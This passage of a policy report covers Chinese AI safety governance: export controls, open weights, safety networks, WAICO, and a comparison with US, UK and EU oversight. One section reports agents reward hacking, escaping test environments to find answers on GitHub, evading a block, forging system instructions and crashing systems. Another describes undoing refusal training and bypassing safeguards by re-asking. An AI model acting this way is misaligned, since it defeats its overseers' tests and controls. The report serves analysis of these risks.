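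Ding and Anderson connect these decisions with the export ban on some offensive AI tools that the Ministry of Commerce proposed on 16 October. The ban gives companies a strong reason to continue making such decisions, but it may not be why Moonshot started. Concordia AI reported Kimi's new limits in a newsletter on 29 October, less than two weeks after the proposal, and changing a model's training usually takes longer than that.

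### What developers disclose about cheating agents

Reward hacking is when an agent gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. OpenAI named it as a main reason its agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face. Colville, now at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, read the technical papers that Chinese companies published in 2026 and found that the companies were all struggling with it. Xiaomi, Z.AI and DeepSeek reported agents that used network access from inside a test environment to look for answers elsewhere, including on the code-sharing site GitHub.

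DeepSeek disclosed the most. When it denied its model access to GitHub, the model got there by another route. The model also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down some of DeepSeek's internal systems. Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's countermeasures in its newsletter of 15 October. The GitHub episode suggests that developers need to stop rewarding answers obtained by cheating as well as block individual routes. Even that may only reduce the problem. In June, Alibaba's Qwen team called reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". DeepSeek could show how well its measures work by publishing how often its agents cheated before and after it introduced them.

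Other companies were less open. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 had sometimes crashed its training systems, but did not mention any tendency to leave a test environment in search of answers. When the American start-up Frontier Security tested K3 in an environment that allowed it to reach some websites, the model went straight to GitHub. A paper from Alibaba found that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its test environment, ahead of models from OpenAI and Anthropic and Alibaba's own Qwen3.8. Alibaba, which competes with Z.AI, did not measure whether the attempts succeeded.

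Colville found no evidence, from companies or outside testers, of a Chinese model breaking out of a properly configured test environment. But Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Both accounts can be true if that environment had a weakness. The public might not hear of a more serious break-out, because Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to publish them. People learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim before OpenAI gave its own account.

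Concordia AI reported in the same October issue that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had set up a new safety department. The company was also expanding its safety tests, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. The first promise requires a department of this kind. Its value depends on whether it can delay a product that the rest of the company wants to launch, and the best evidence for outsiders would be a case in which it had done so.

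### What changes when a company publishes the weights

Companies protect models hosted on their own servers with several safeguards. Most of these safeguards stop working, or work less well, once someone else has a copy of the model.

| Safeguard | On the company's servers | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on questions and answers | The company runs and updates them | Gone, unless the new operator adds its own |
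| Monitoring and bans | The company can cut off an abusive user | The company sees nothing and can ban nobody |
| Training the model to refuse | The company can correct mistakes in the next version | The user can train the model to comply |
| Leaving out dangerous material | The ability stays weak | The ability stays weak until someone trains it back in |
| Licence conditions | The company can end the contract | The company can sue a firm it can identify, but not an anonymous criminal |

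Refusal training is easy to undo because it is only one more round of training. A user can show the model examples of harmful requests followed by helpful answers, and adjust the weights until it imitates those answers. This takes far less computing than the original training. A developer that later discovers a serious flaw can publish a better version but cannot make anyone delete the old one.

There is also evidence of actual harm. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Their finding does not show how much the open weights contributed, because the hackers might have managed with another model or with ordinary tools.

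Supporters of openness can point out that hosted models are not always well protected either. According to Colville's newsletter, AI Under Heaven, the AI Security Institute found that people could get around DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards just by asking again. Where safeguards are that weak, keeping the weights private would mainly help the company notice abuse and stop it.

Openness also allows more scrutiny, because independent researchers can study an open-weight model without its developer's permission, repeat published tests and look inside the model for the causes of a failure. CAICT, for example, tested 15 open-source coding models. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in to its own systems.

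Open weights give far more people access to good models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that businesses can run these models on their own machines, which gives them more control over their data and costs. Other companies can also supply a model when its developer runs out of capacity. Three days after launching Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing power, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

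The weight of these arguments depends on what a model can do. The benefits of openness probably outweigh the risks for a model that can only write simple malware, because attackers gain little they did not already have. The fact that open weights cannot be recalled matters much more for a model that could help cause an epidemic or find serious software flaws faster than software makers can fix them. Chinese developers could therefore support open weights in general and still keep their most dangerous models closed. None of the signatories to the 2025 framework promised to do so at a particular level of danger, since each sets its own baselines.

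The government also has strategic reasons to support open weights. Developers around the world have built on Chinese models, which are the basis for about 70 per cent of derivative models on Hugging Face, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider them unacceptably risky. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks a major security incident could change their minds. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests officials might take a middle course and apply different rules to different grades of model.

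Companies may close some models for commercial reasons before the government makes them do so. Schaefer wrote in DigiChina's forum that the rising cost of training makes companies more tempted to sell access and keep the weights private. Leaders of Chinese laboratories told Alvin Wang Graylin in July that they had felt no government pressure to close their models, and that Alibaba's more closed approach was a business decision.

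### What the October export controls cover

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require a licence to export the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The proposal was still a draft on 20 November, when the law firm Akin published *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

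The proposed bans cover:

- AI that generates malicious code and adapts it to avoid detection, if it meets set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems
- large models offered as services after training on China's "core data", the most sensitive legal category of data
- high-performance agents used in highly sensitive settings, such as defence
- certain systems for checking whether data crossing the border contain deepfakes

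Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model was trained with at least 10^26 calculations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities. Exporting the technology of models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category, would also require a licence, under a separate entry. The Straits Times presented the size and ranking conditions as applying only to models trained on important data. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal, who go through the draft item by item, list those conditions separately from the important-data entry, so size alone would be enough to require a licence.

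The licence list also covers advanced agents, some chip designs, software that finds vulnerabilities, and technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips.

ChinaTalk reported that in October no released Chinese model was thought to have met the first condition, and that the largest had used about a fifth of the computing it specifies. Four models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, exceeded 2 trillion parameters. The ranking condition could apply to many more, because the ministries did not say which rankings count. A high rank for usage or training efficiency might be enough.

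How a model reaches foreign users matters as much as its size:

| Way of reaching users abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Online access, apps, or small versions on users' devices | Outside the controls on models |
| Installing a licence-controlled model on servers abroad | Covered, with an automatic licence possible on the company's own cloud |
| Publishing the weights of a licence-controlled model | Covered, with an automatic licence |
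| Technology that is already public | Exempt |

The ministry told journalists, in answers reproduced by ITHome, that automatic licences would allow companies to export almost as soon as they reported. Colville points out that China has no established procedure for automatic technology licences. Automatic licences for goods usually take ten working days. He expects officials to use the system mainly to monitor releases, but notes that it would also let them delay or block one.

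Companies already have to register before transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad, licensing it to a foreign user or passing control of it to a foreign owner. It is less clear whether they must register before publishing model weights. ChinaTalk noticed that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases.

The size condition would not have covered GLM-5.3, which has about 744 billion parameters, even though its developer thought it risky enough to delay. The entries on rankings or vulnerability discovery might cover a similar model in future. The size condition would also require a licence for a huge model with no dangerous abilities. Online access is exempt, so a foreign criminal could use a restricted model online without a licence. This exemption makes some sense for safety, because the company can monitor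 online use, but it also protects the company's trade secrets and sales.

The ban on malicious-code technology is closer to a safety rule. A company could not use an automatic licence to publish a model covered by the ban, because those licences are only for the less strictly controlled group. Companies therefore have a good reason to reduce their models' offensive abilities before publishing them. The ministries will have to clarify whether the ban covers general-purpose models that happen to be good at hacking.

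### Whether scarce computing power limits safety testing

Chinese developers partly blame American restrictions on advanced chips for their weak testing. Several told Graylin in Shanghai that laboratories short of computing power are more likely to cut corners, and that the United States would supply more if it really cared about safety. Chinese laboratories do face a shortage. According to Graylin and colleagues, people in the industry put Huawei's AI chips about two generations behind the leading international ones, and Chinese companies still train frontier models largely on foreign chips through partners abroad.

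The opposing argument is that chip restrictions make the whole field safer by preserving the American lead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that American companies can slow down to deal with risks only while they stay ahead of less cautious Chinese projects. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the British institute GovAI, questions this in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. None of the people Qian asked in Washington had a clear answer about how large a lead would be enough, although Chinese models have consistently scored lower on capability tests. If no lead is ever large enough, the restrictions will not produce the promised slowdown.

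The laboratories' complaint is strongest for tests of agents, which may have to run for hours on many tasks. It is weak for a refusal test of a thousand questions, which uses very little computing compared with serving millions of customers. Companies also choose how to use their chips, and regulators influence that choice. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that companies spend the overwhelming majority of their required testing time on content, such as political answers.

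More chips might therefore lead to larger models and faster services without much more testing. A foreign government or cloud company could check this by offering Chinese developers free computing time reserved for safety tests, on condition that they publish the results.

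## Conferences and the expert networks behind them

Chinese regulators, developers and foreign researchers often meet at large government-backed conferences. Officials often announce policies or publish technical documents at these events, although a conference cannot require a company to test a model. Because China spreads AI security work across so many bodies, conferences are also among the few places where outsiders can meet several of them in the same week.

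### What happens at a conference

Officials can propose something at a conference before working out the details. On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai that China wanted to create a global AI cooperation organisation, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. According to Concordia AI, official media added three broad goals and a "tentative" headquarters in Shanghai, but no timetable. A deputy foreign minister then invited other countries to help design the organisation.

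Well-known events also draw attention to technical documents. During National Cybersecurity Awareness Week in September 2025, China Telecom published a white paper on AI agent security with Huawei, Ant Group, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and others. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025) reports that it sorts risks by what an agent is doing (perceiving, planning, remembering or acting) and recommends 33 measures. OpenClaw appeared about two months later, and so many Chinese users left it open to the internet that the advice evidently did not reach everyone who needed it.

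Companies use conferences to display products. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 2 November 2026, DBAPP Security showed "digital employees", agents that check code for flaws and test a customer's defences by attacking them. Qi An Xin showed a platform on which people and agents write software together. Both are security companies, but only DBAPP's product is mainly for security. Global Times' *Wuzhen expo showcases China's broader AI integration, other digital advances* (2026) took its descriptions from the companies' material. A buyer would still need to know whether an intruder could take over an agent that has permission to attack the network.

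Organisers of the same summit also selected 11 outstanding cases from more than 360 submissions and gave awards to 20 of more than 430 technologies, according to Global Times' *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (2026). The 11 cases were meant to illustrate "a community with a shared future in cyberspace", a Chinese diplomatic slogan.

Conferences bring officials together with companies and foreign experts. The speakers at a forum on frontier models in Wuzhen in November 2025 included CAC chief engineer Wu Dong, Hu Zhenquan of the security company 360, a technology chief from Cisco's Chinese business and a former Swiss cyber defence official. People's Daily's *Governance, tech key to healthy AI* (2025) reports that Hu recommended using AI to protect AI systems. Regulators can learn a lot from people who see attacks every day, but Hu was also recommending the kind of product his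 company sells.

### Who runs the events

The name of a conference gives little idea of who controls the programme.

| Event | Who organises it | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| World AI Conference (WAIC), Shanghai | Shanghai's government, with national ministries | Foreign governments, researchers, investors and customers |
| World Internet Conference, Wuzhen | An organisation of the same name, based in Beijing | Foreign officials and internet companies |
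| National Cybersecurity Awareness Week | The CAC, with other ministries | The general public |
| ISC.AI | 360 | Security specialists and customers |
| Beijing Cyber Security Conference | Qi An Xin | Security specialists and customers |

WAIC and the World Internet Conference are diplomatic gatherings as well as trade fairs. In July 2026 Xi Jinping attended WAIC for the first time, joined by the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand. More than 1,100 companies exhibited and visits exceeded 400,000, according to Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China's AI Industry Is Growing Up*. Safety has also become more prominent at WAIC. The 2025 conference was the first to devote a main session to it, although Concordia AI counted 16 safety and governance forums that year, only one more than in 2024. In 2026 Concordia's head, Brian Tse,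 noticed more discussion of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and Sixth Tone reported that attention was moving from harmful text to agents.

The World Internet Conference (2026) describes itself as an international organisation established in July 2022. Five of its six founders are Chinese: CNCERT, the national internet registry CNNIC, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhijiang Lab. The sixth is GSMA, the global association of mobile operators. CNCERT therefore helps run a diplomatic platform as well as issuing threat warnings.

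The organisation also holds smaller events, such as a forum on AI security in Hong Kong on 14 April 2026. The forum's organisers included CNCERT and Zhongguancun Laboratory, and its supporters included the security company Sangfor and the chip designer Hygon.

The National Cybersecurity Awareness Week is a public campaign that gives advice on matters such as fraud and passwords. TC260 also used it to release the latest edition of its risk framework, on 14 September 2026. At the vendor-led conferences, the host decides how to present its own products, as 360 did with its vulnerability-hunting tool at ISC.AI in June 2026.

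After that, the largest AI security event of the autumn was the Wuzhen summit of 2–5 November. In his opening speech, Li Qiang listed cyberattacks, data poisoning, hallucination and deepfakes among the dangers, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. One of his four proposals combined preventing loss of control and misuse with opposing a "digital iron curtain", meaning foreign restrictions on technology. TC260 had already linked the two issues by listing export controls among the inherent risks of AI. Foreign governments that want to discuss rogue agents with China should therefore expect it to raise chip restrictions as well.

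Qi An Xin warned at the Wuzhen summit that advanced models can find network flaws and turn them into weapons in hours instead of months, and called for AI defences, as The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026) reported. The company profits from such fears, but Z.AI's results for GLM-5.3 suggest the same.

### How China's safety network began

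The scientists who appear at these conferences also built the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). In November 2023, Chinese officials attended the summit at Bletchley Park in England where Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes. In interviews for the Carnegie Endowment with people involved, Singer and colleagues found that the announcements motivated a small group of well-connected Chinese experts to seek a counterpart.

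In June 2024, several Chinese panellists at a conference in Beijing publicly welcomed the idea. The following month, the Communist Party's leaders adopted the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety, but did not name the dangers they had in mind. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up competing institutions, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute.

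The government avoided choosing between them. In February 2025 a coalition presented CnAISDA at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its founders include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

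Singer and colleagues found CCID the most surprising of these. It belongs to MIIT, supports bodies such as the semiconductor industry association and has done little work on AI. They suggest it may provide administrative help, or represent industrial development in a group otherwise concerned with safety. The network's names reflect a similar balance. The English name puts "safety" before "development", but the Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) puts "development" first and calls the body a "research network" rather than an "association".

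The network is centred on Tsinghua University and uses its address and telephone number. Its best-known figures are Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Xue Lan, a policy scholar who advises the State Council. Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister now at Tsinghua, does not appear on the network's website but wrote a newspaper article about its launch. Zeng Yi, who leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, represents the Chinese Academy of Sciences' side of the network.

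These people matter more than the organisation's legal form because they know both foreign scientists and Chinese leaders. Yao helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. The fourth took place in Shanghai just before WAIC 2025. Yao, Xue and Fu signed its closing statement with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They warned that some AI systems already show the ability and the tendency to undermine human control, and called for limits on AI behaviour that other countries could verify.

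Hinton and Yao also met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, that week. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI three months earlier, told the conference that AI in charge of its own training could develop in ways humans cannot predict or control. TC260 expressed a very similar concern in its 2026 framework. The scientists may have influenced official thinking, but the drafters could also have taken the idea from published research or from events.

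### Whether CnAISDA now tests models

In June 2025 Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad. It also advised the government but, unlike the British and American institutes, was not set up to test frontier models independently. This arrangement allowed China to join international discussions without placing new duties on its developers.

At WAIC in July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre under the NDRC, said that the founders had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI called this the first time an official had publicly confirmed that support. Huo did not mention a budget or any right to inspect models.

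CnAISDA's work has also become more technical. On 18 July 2026 it held a closed workshop in Shanghai on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. The more than 70 participants included members of delegations from the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, India and the Netherlands, and science officials from embassies. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, describes three presentations. Xue Lan discussed how to assess a country's AI capability, and Xu Wei of Tsinghua discussed safety benchmarks. Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "safety capability maturity model". Maturity models normally grade how well an organisation manages safety, not how a particular AI model behaves.

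Yao opened the workshop by describing Tsinghua's progress on safety benchmarks and on software that evaluates frontier models automatically. He named misuse, loss of control during long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" as risks. He argued that shared standards and reproducible tests would build trust.

The workshop involved CnAISDA in discussions of testing but did not make it a testing body. Yao presented Tsinghua's evaluation work, and the maturity model came from the Shanghai laboratory. Participants also discussed what role AI safety institutions should have, which was apparently still unsettled. Despite the title, the institute's account gives no details about protecting a power grid, hospital or bank. On this evidence, the Carnegie finding still holds. CnAISDA could change that without new legal powers by having two of its members test the same open-weight model and publishing both sets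 of results under its own name.

### Two proposals from the 2025 Action Plan

WAIC 2025 also produced a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals for international cooperation, including sharing information about threats, tracing misuse and writing safety guidelines for open-source developers. Concordia AI found the safety proposals detailed but their future uncertain, because the plan was issued in the conference's name and did not identify a government body to carry it out.

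The plan called for the early launch of two UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. Both now exist. Yao Xu (2026) writes in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a Fudan University report, that the panel has 40 experts and that governments discussed its preliminary findings at the first dialogue, held in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. China can fairly claim to have supported both bodies. But the UN had proposed them before the plan appeared, so their launch is weak evidence that the plan had any effect.

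The plan also called for shared platforms where countries would run safety tests and recognise each other's results. A British institute could then rely on a Chinese test of an agent without repeating it, and vice versa. Both sides would have to test the same version of the model with the same questions, score the answers in the same way and agree how far their results could differ. Chinese testers have not yet managed this among themselves, as the very different biology results from Concordia AI and ForesightSafety Bench showed.

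A year later, the participants in CnAISDA's workshop were still discussing mutual recognition, and Tsinghua's account mentions no agreement. There is some demand for such an agreement. Alvin Wang Graylin heard several people at WAIC 2026 spontaneously support an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Graylin and colleagues report. A small trial with one open-weight model and one narrow test, such as whether the model obeys an order to stop, would be a more realistic start than a global platform.

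### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li Qiang's July 2025 proposal progressed faster than the Action Plan's proposal on testing. China and 28 other countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, 38 countries had signed.

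Under the agreement, a council of members makes decisions and a secretariat carries them out. The council can set up working groups and admit other states and international organisations as observers. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists three priorities for WAICO: helping developing countries acquire AI skills and technology, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work. The agreement also mentions reducing risks and promoting safe AI, but none of the three priorities involves testing models.

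The organisation is still being set up. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Beijing Daily. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to do so and would press ahead with setting up the organisation, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month. The Russian site Klerk.ru reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting it, so it may have confused the two.

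Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a "first summit" of WAICO in Beijing, where Iran proposed an AI ethics department and condemned military uses of AI. The article wrongly lists Iran among the countries that signed on 16 July, so its description of the meeting may also be unreliable. The meeting may have been a preparatory session. If the report is broadly right, members will bring their own political disputes to WAICO as well as requests for training.

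### A rival to the UN or a partner

One reading is that China created WAICO to get ahead of the UN. Graylin sets out the argument that a separate organisation could set standards, and make members dependent on Chinese technology, before the UN agrees on anything binding. The signing took place nine days after the UN dialogue in Geneva. No member of the G7 or the European Union had signed, as The Business Times' *Waico* pointed out, and few of the signatories develop advanced models, so China is likely to dominate technical work.

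WAICO would not need formal authority to have this effect. For example, it might train officials on Chinese systems, and those officials could then adopt Chinese test methods at home and require suppliers to pass the tests. Some dependence on Chinese technology already exists. Yao Xu's report describes a Malaysian company that runs DeepSeek's models on Chinese AI chips, and a Malaysian national platform that uses models from Z.AI. Malaysia is a founding member of WAICO, but these choices predate the organisation. Cheap and open Chinese models may therefore do more to spread Chinese standards than any decision by the council.

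The opposite reading is that WAICO will do work the UN wants done. At the Geneva dialogue, Guterres proposed a global fund for skills, data and affordable computing, which closely resembles WAICO's agenda. More than 1,500 organisations and governments had submitted views beforehand, with most non-government groups putting safety first and governments putting capacity building first. In support of this reading, Zeng Yi, who served on a UN advisory body on AI, argues in *China's AI initiative focuses on openness, risk management* (2026) that most existing intergovernmental bodies on AI neglected developing countries and gave the UN too little support.

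Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi had launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His attendance and comment make open conflict with the UN less likely, although he was unlikely to call WAICO a threat while he was a guest at the host's conference. The agreement also promises to respect the UN Charter, but that is an easy promise to make. The leaders of the BRICS group, which includes China, Russia and Brazil, had earlier issued a declaration against duplication in global AI governance, yet those three countries then helped to found WAICO, whose work overlaps with the UN's.

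WAICO may have been aimed more at the United States than at the UN. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told the Associated Press that it could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group that cooperates on AI supply chains. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) lists Japan, Britain, Australia and India among Pax Silica's members. On this view, China can compete with Washington for partners while supporting the UN, where developing countries have most of the votes.

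Graylin thinks the first reading is right about China's intentions and the second about what WAICO will do. He recommends that other countries seek observer status and take part in any work on evaluation standards. This would require little of them, and they would see early whether the council sent its draft standards to the UN and established international standards bodies or asked members to adopt them directly. Members could also ask for help that Chinese institutions can already provide, such as training in how to test an open-weight model before a ministry or hospital installs it.

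## How the Chinese arrangements compare with those of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Among China, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, only the EU has given a public authority a clear legal right to examine an advanced AI model because it may be dangerous. The American and British governments mostly rely on developers to cooperate. China has the tightest control over which AI services reach the public, but its officials use that control mainly to police content.

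Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, tests models that companies agree to share. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, was renamed in 2026 from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. In the EU, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act and has been able to fine their developers since 2 August 2026.

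| Question | China | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can demand access to a model? | No body has a clear right under the AI rules | No federal testing body; agencies ask developers | Nobody; the institute asks developers | The Commission |
| When do checks happen? | Before a public service opens and after important updates | Up to 30 days before first release, if the developer agrees | Before release if the developer agrees, or afterwards | The developer assesses the model; the Commission can also examine it |
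| Which risks get most attention? | Political content, discrimination and other harmful output | Cyberattacks and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, loss of control | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation |
| Who publishes results? | State institutes and researchers, sometimes without naming models | Developers; CAISSI has stopped | The institute, in part | Developers, often only in summary |
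| Who can stop a release? | The CAC, for public services | The developer; the Commerce Department in some export cases | The developer | The Commission can ask for a withdrawal and fine a developer that refuses |
| How do officials learn of threats? | Compulsory reports to state platforms | Mostly voluntary reports on AI incidents | Mostly voluntary reports on AI incidents | Compulsory reports of serious incidents |

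### Access to unreleased models

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any such model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can demand documents and, if they are not enough, test the model itself. But it does not license models, so a developer can release one before any official has tested it.

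American officials have to ask developers for access to their models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). A model that reaches a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

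The director of the NSA sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that no outside expert could catch a mistake and proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it.

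Britain's institute also needs developers' consent, but it has more money. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House pushed out a new CAISSI director in April, four days into the job, because he had worked for Anthropic, the Asia Society reports. His successor resigned after a few months. In November two former officials said that the government had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could now alter or suppress findings, while others hope that closer ties will bring the centre more money.

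China's AI rules do not give officials an explicit right to inspect an unreleased frontier model, although its security laws oblige companies to help state investigators. A company may also find it hard to refuse an informal request from the regulator that clears its chatbots. Officials do discuss unreleased models with companies, but the reported meetings were about foreign access rather than safety. In July 2026, as Graylin and colleagues note, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that these meetings concerned restricting use abroad of China's most capable models, including unreleased ones.

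### The dangers each system looks for

The American order concentrates on cyberattacks. The Asia Society warns that a process designed for cyber defence may miss biological dangers and models that act on their own. Separately, the National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models since April 2024 for their ability to help with nuclear and radiological weapons, in a Top Secret setting that lets testers use knowledge no public benchmark could contain.

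Britain's institute tests for a wider range of risks: cyber, chemical and biological misuse, signs that a model could escape control, and ways around a model's safeguards. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists four main risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. China's filing tests, by contrast, mostly cover what a chatbot says.

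Some American states have gone further than the federal government. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. The requirement covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large developers from 2028. Those audits will be most useful if the auditors can test the models directly, since a company can follow all its own procedures and still miss a model's dangerous ability.

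Western developers also set their own limits. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to have safeguards in place before releasing a model with a "high" level of dangerous ability. If the level was "critical", it promised to have safeguards during development too. The framework therefore covers the period before release, which China's filing rules leave out. But OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards.

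California's law gives such promises some legal force, because a large developer that breaks its own plan can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The red and yellow lines that the Shanghai AI Laboratory drew with Concordia AI work similarly to OpenAI's levels, but no Chinese law penalises a developer for ignoring them.

### Who publishes what

China publishes its filing standard, so anyone can read the pass marks, but companies can keep their scores private. In the American classified process, outsiders can see neither the test nor the scores. Officials have a reason for this secrecy, since a published threshold could reveal what the NSA knows about attacking and defending networks, but it leaves the public to trust the agency's judgement.

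CAISSI used to publish evaluations. In June 2026 officials told it to pause publication while they carried out the executive order, according to the Asia Society. In August Congress began asking about the pause, and by November the centre had still not resumed publication. Developers' own reports are now the main public evidence about many American models.

Britain's institute publishes some of its results and names the models, including DeepSeek's, whose cyber safeguards it found easy to get around. Customers can act on these results, but not on CAICT's grades for coding models, because those are anonymised. Developers that follow the EU's code send detailed safety reports to the Commission but may publish only a summary, so European officials can know much more than customers.

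### Who can stop a release

The CAC can block a chatbot from being offered to the Chinese public or shut down one that is already running. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, and it remains uncertain whether it is willing to use them against a major developer.

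Neither the US nor the UK government has a general power to block a dangerous model. But in 2026, according to the Asia Society, the US Commerce Department used export-control rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 because it feared adversaries could jailbreak it. American officials can therefore restrict a model when they can present the danger as foreign, but the same rules would do little about a model whose domestic use endangered Americans.

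In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised internal controls and outside auditors in a White House accord. The accord is voluntary, and the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance, ABC News reported. For now it resembles the pledges that Chinese companies made through the AIIA.

### How threats are shared

China's duty to report product vulnerabilities to MIIT within two days has a partial equivalent in the EU. Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities within 24 hours, but only those that attackers are already exploiting. The Chinese duty also covers vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited yet.

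The EU's code sets deadlines for reporting AI incidents based on the harm, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for lesser harms. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The federal executive order of June 2026 called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Federal agencies also ask, but do not require, developers to report cases in which AI agents act outside their instructions.

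### Do Chinese models go untested without a central institute?

Some foreign observers reason that Chinese frontier models go untested because China has no central safety institute and testing frontier models requires one.

CnAISDA, the network that represents China abroad, does not test models itself, and no Chinese ministry has a dedicated centre like Britain's.

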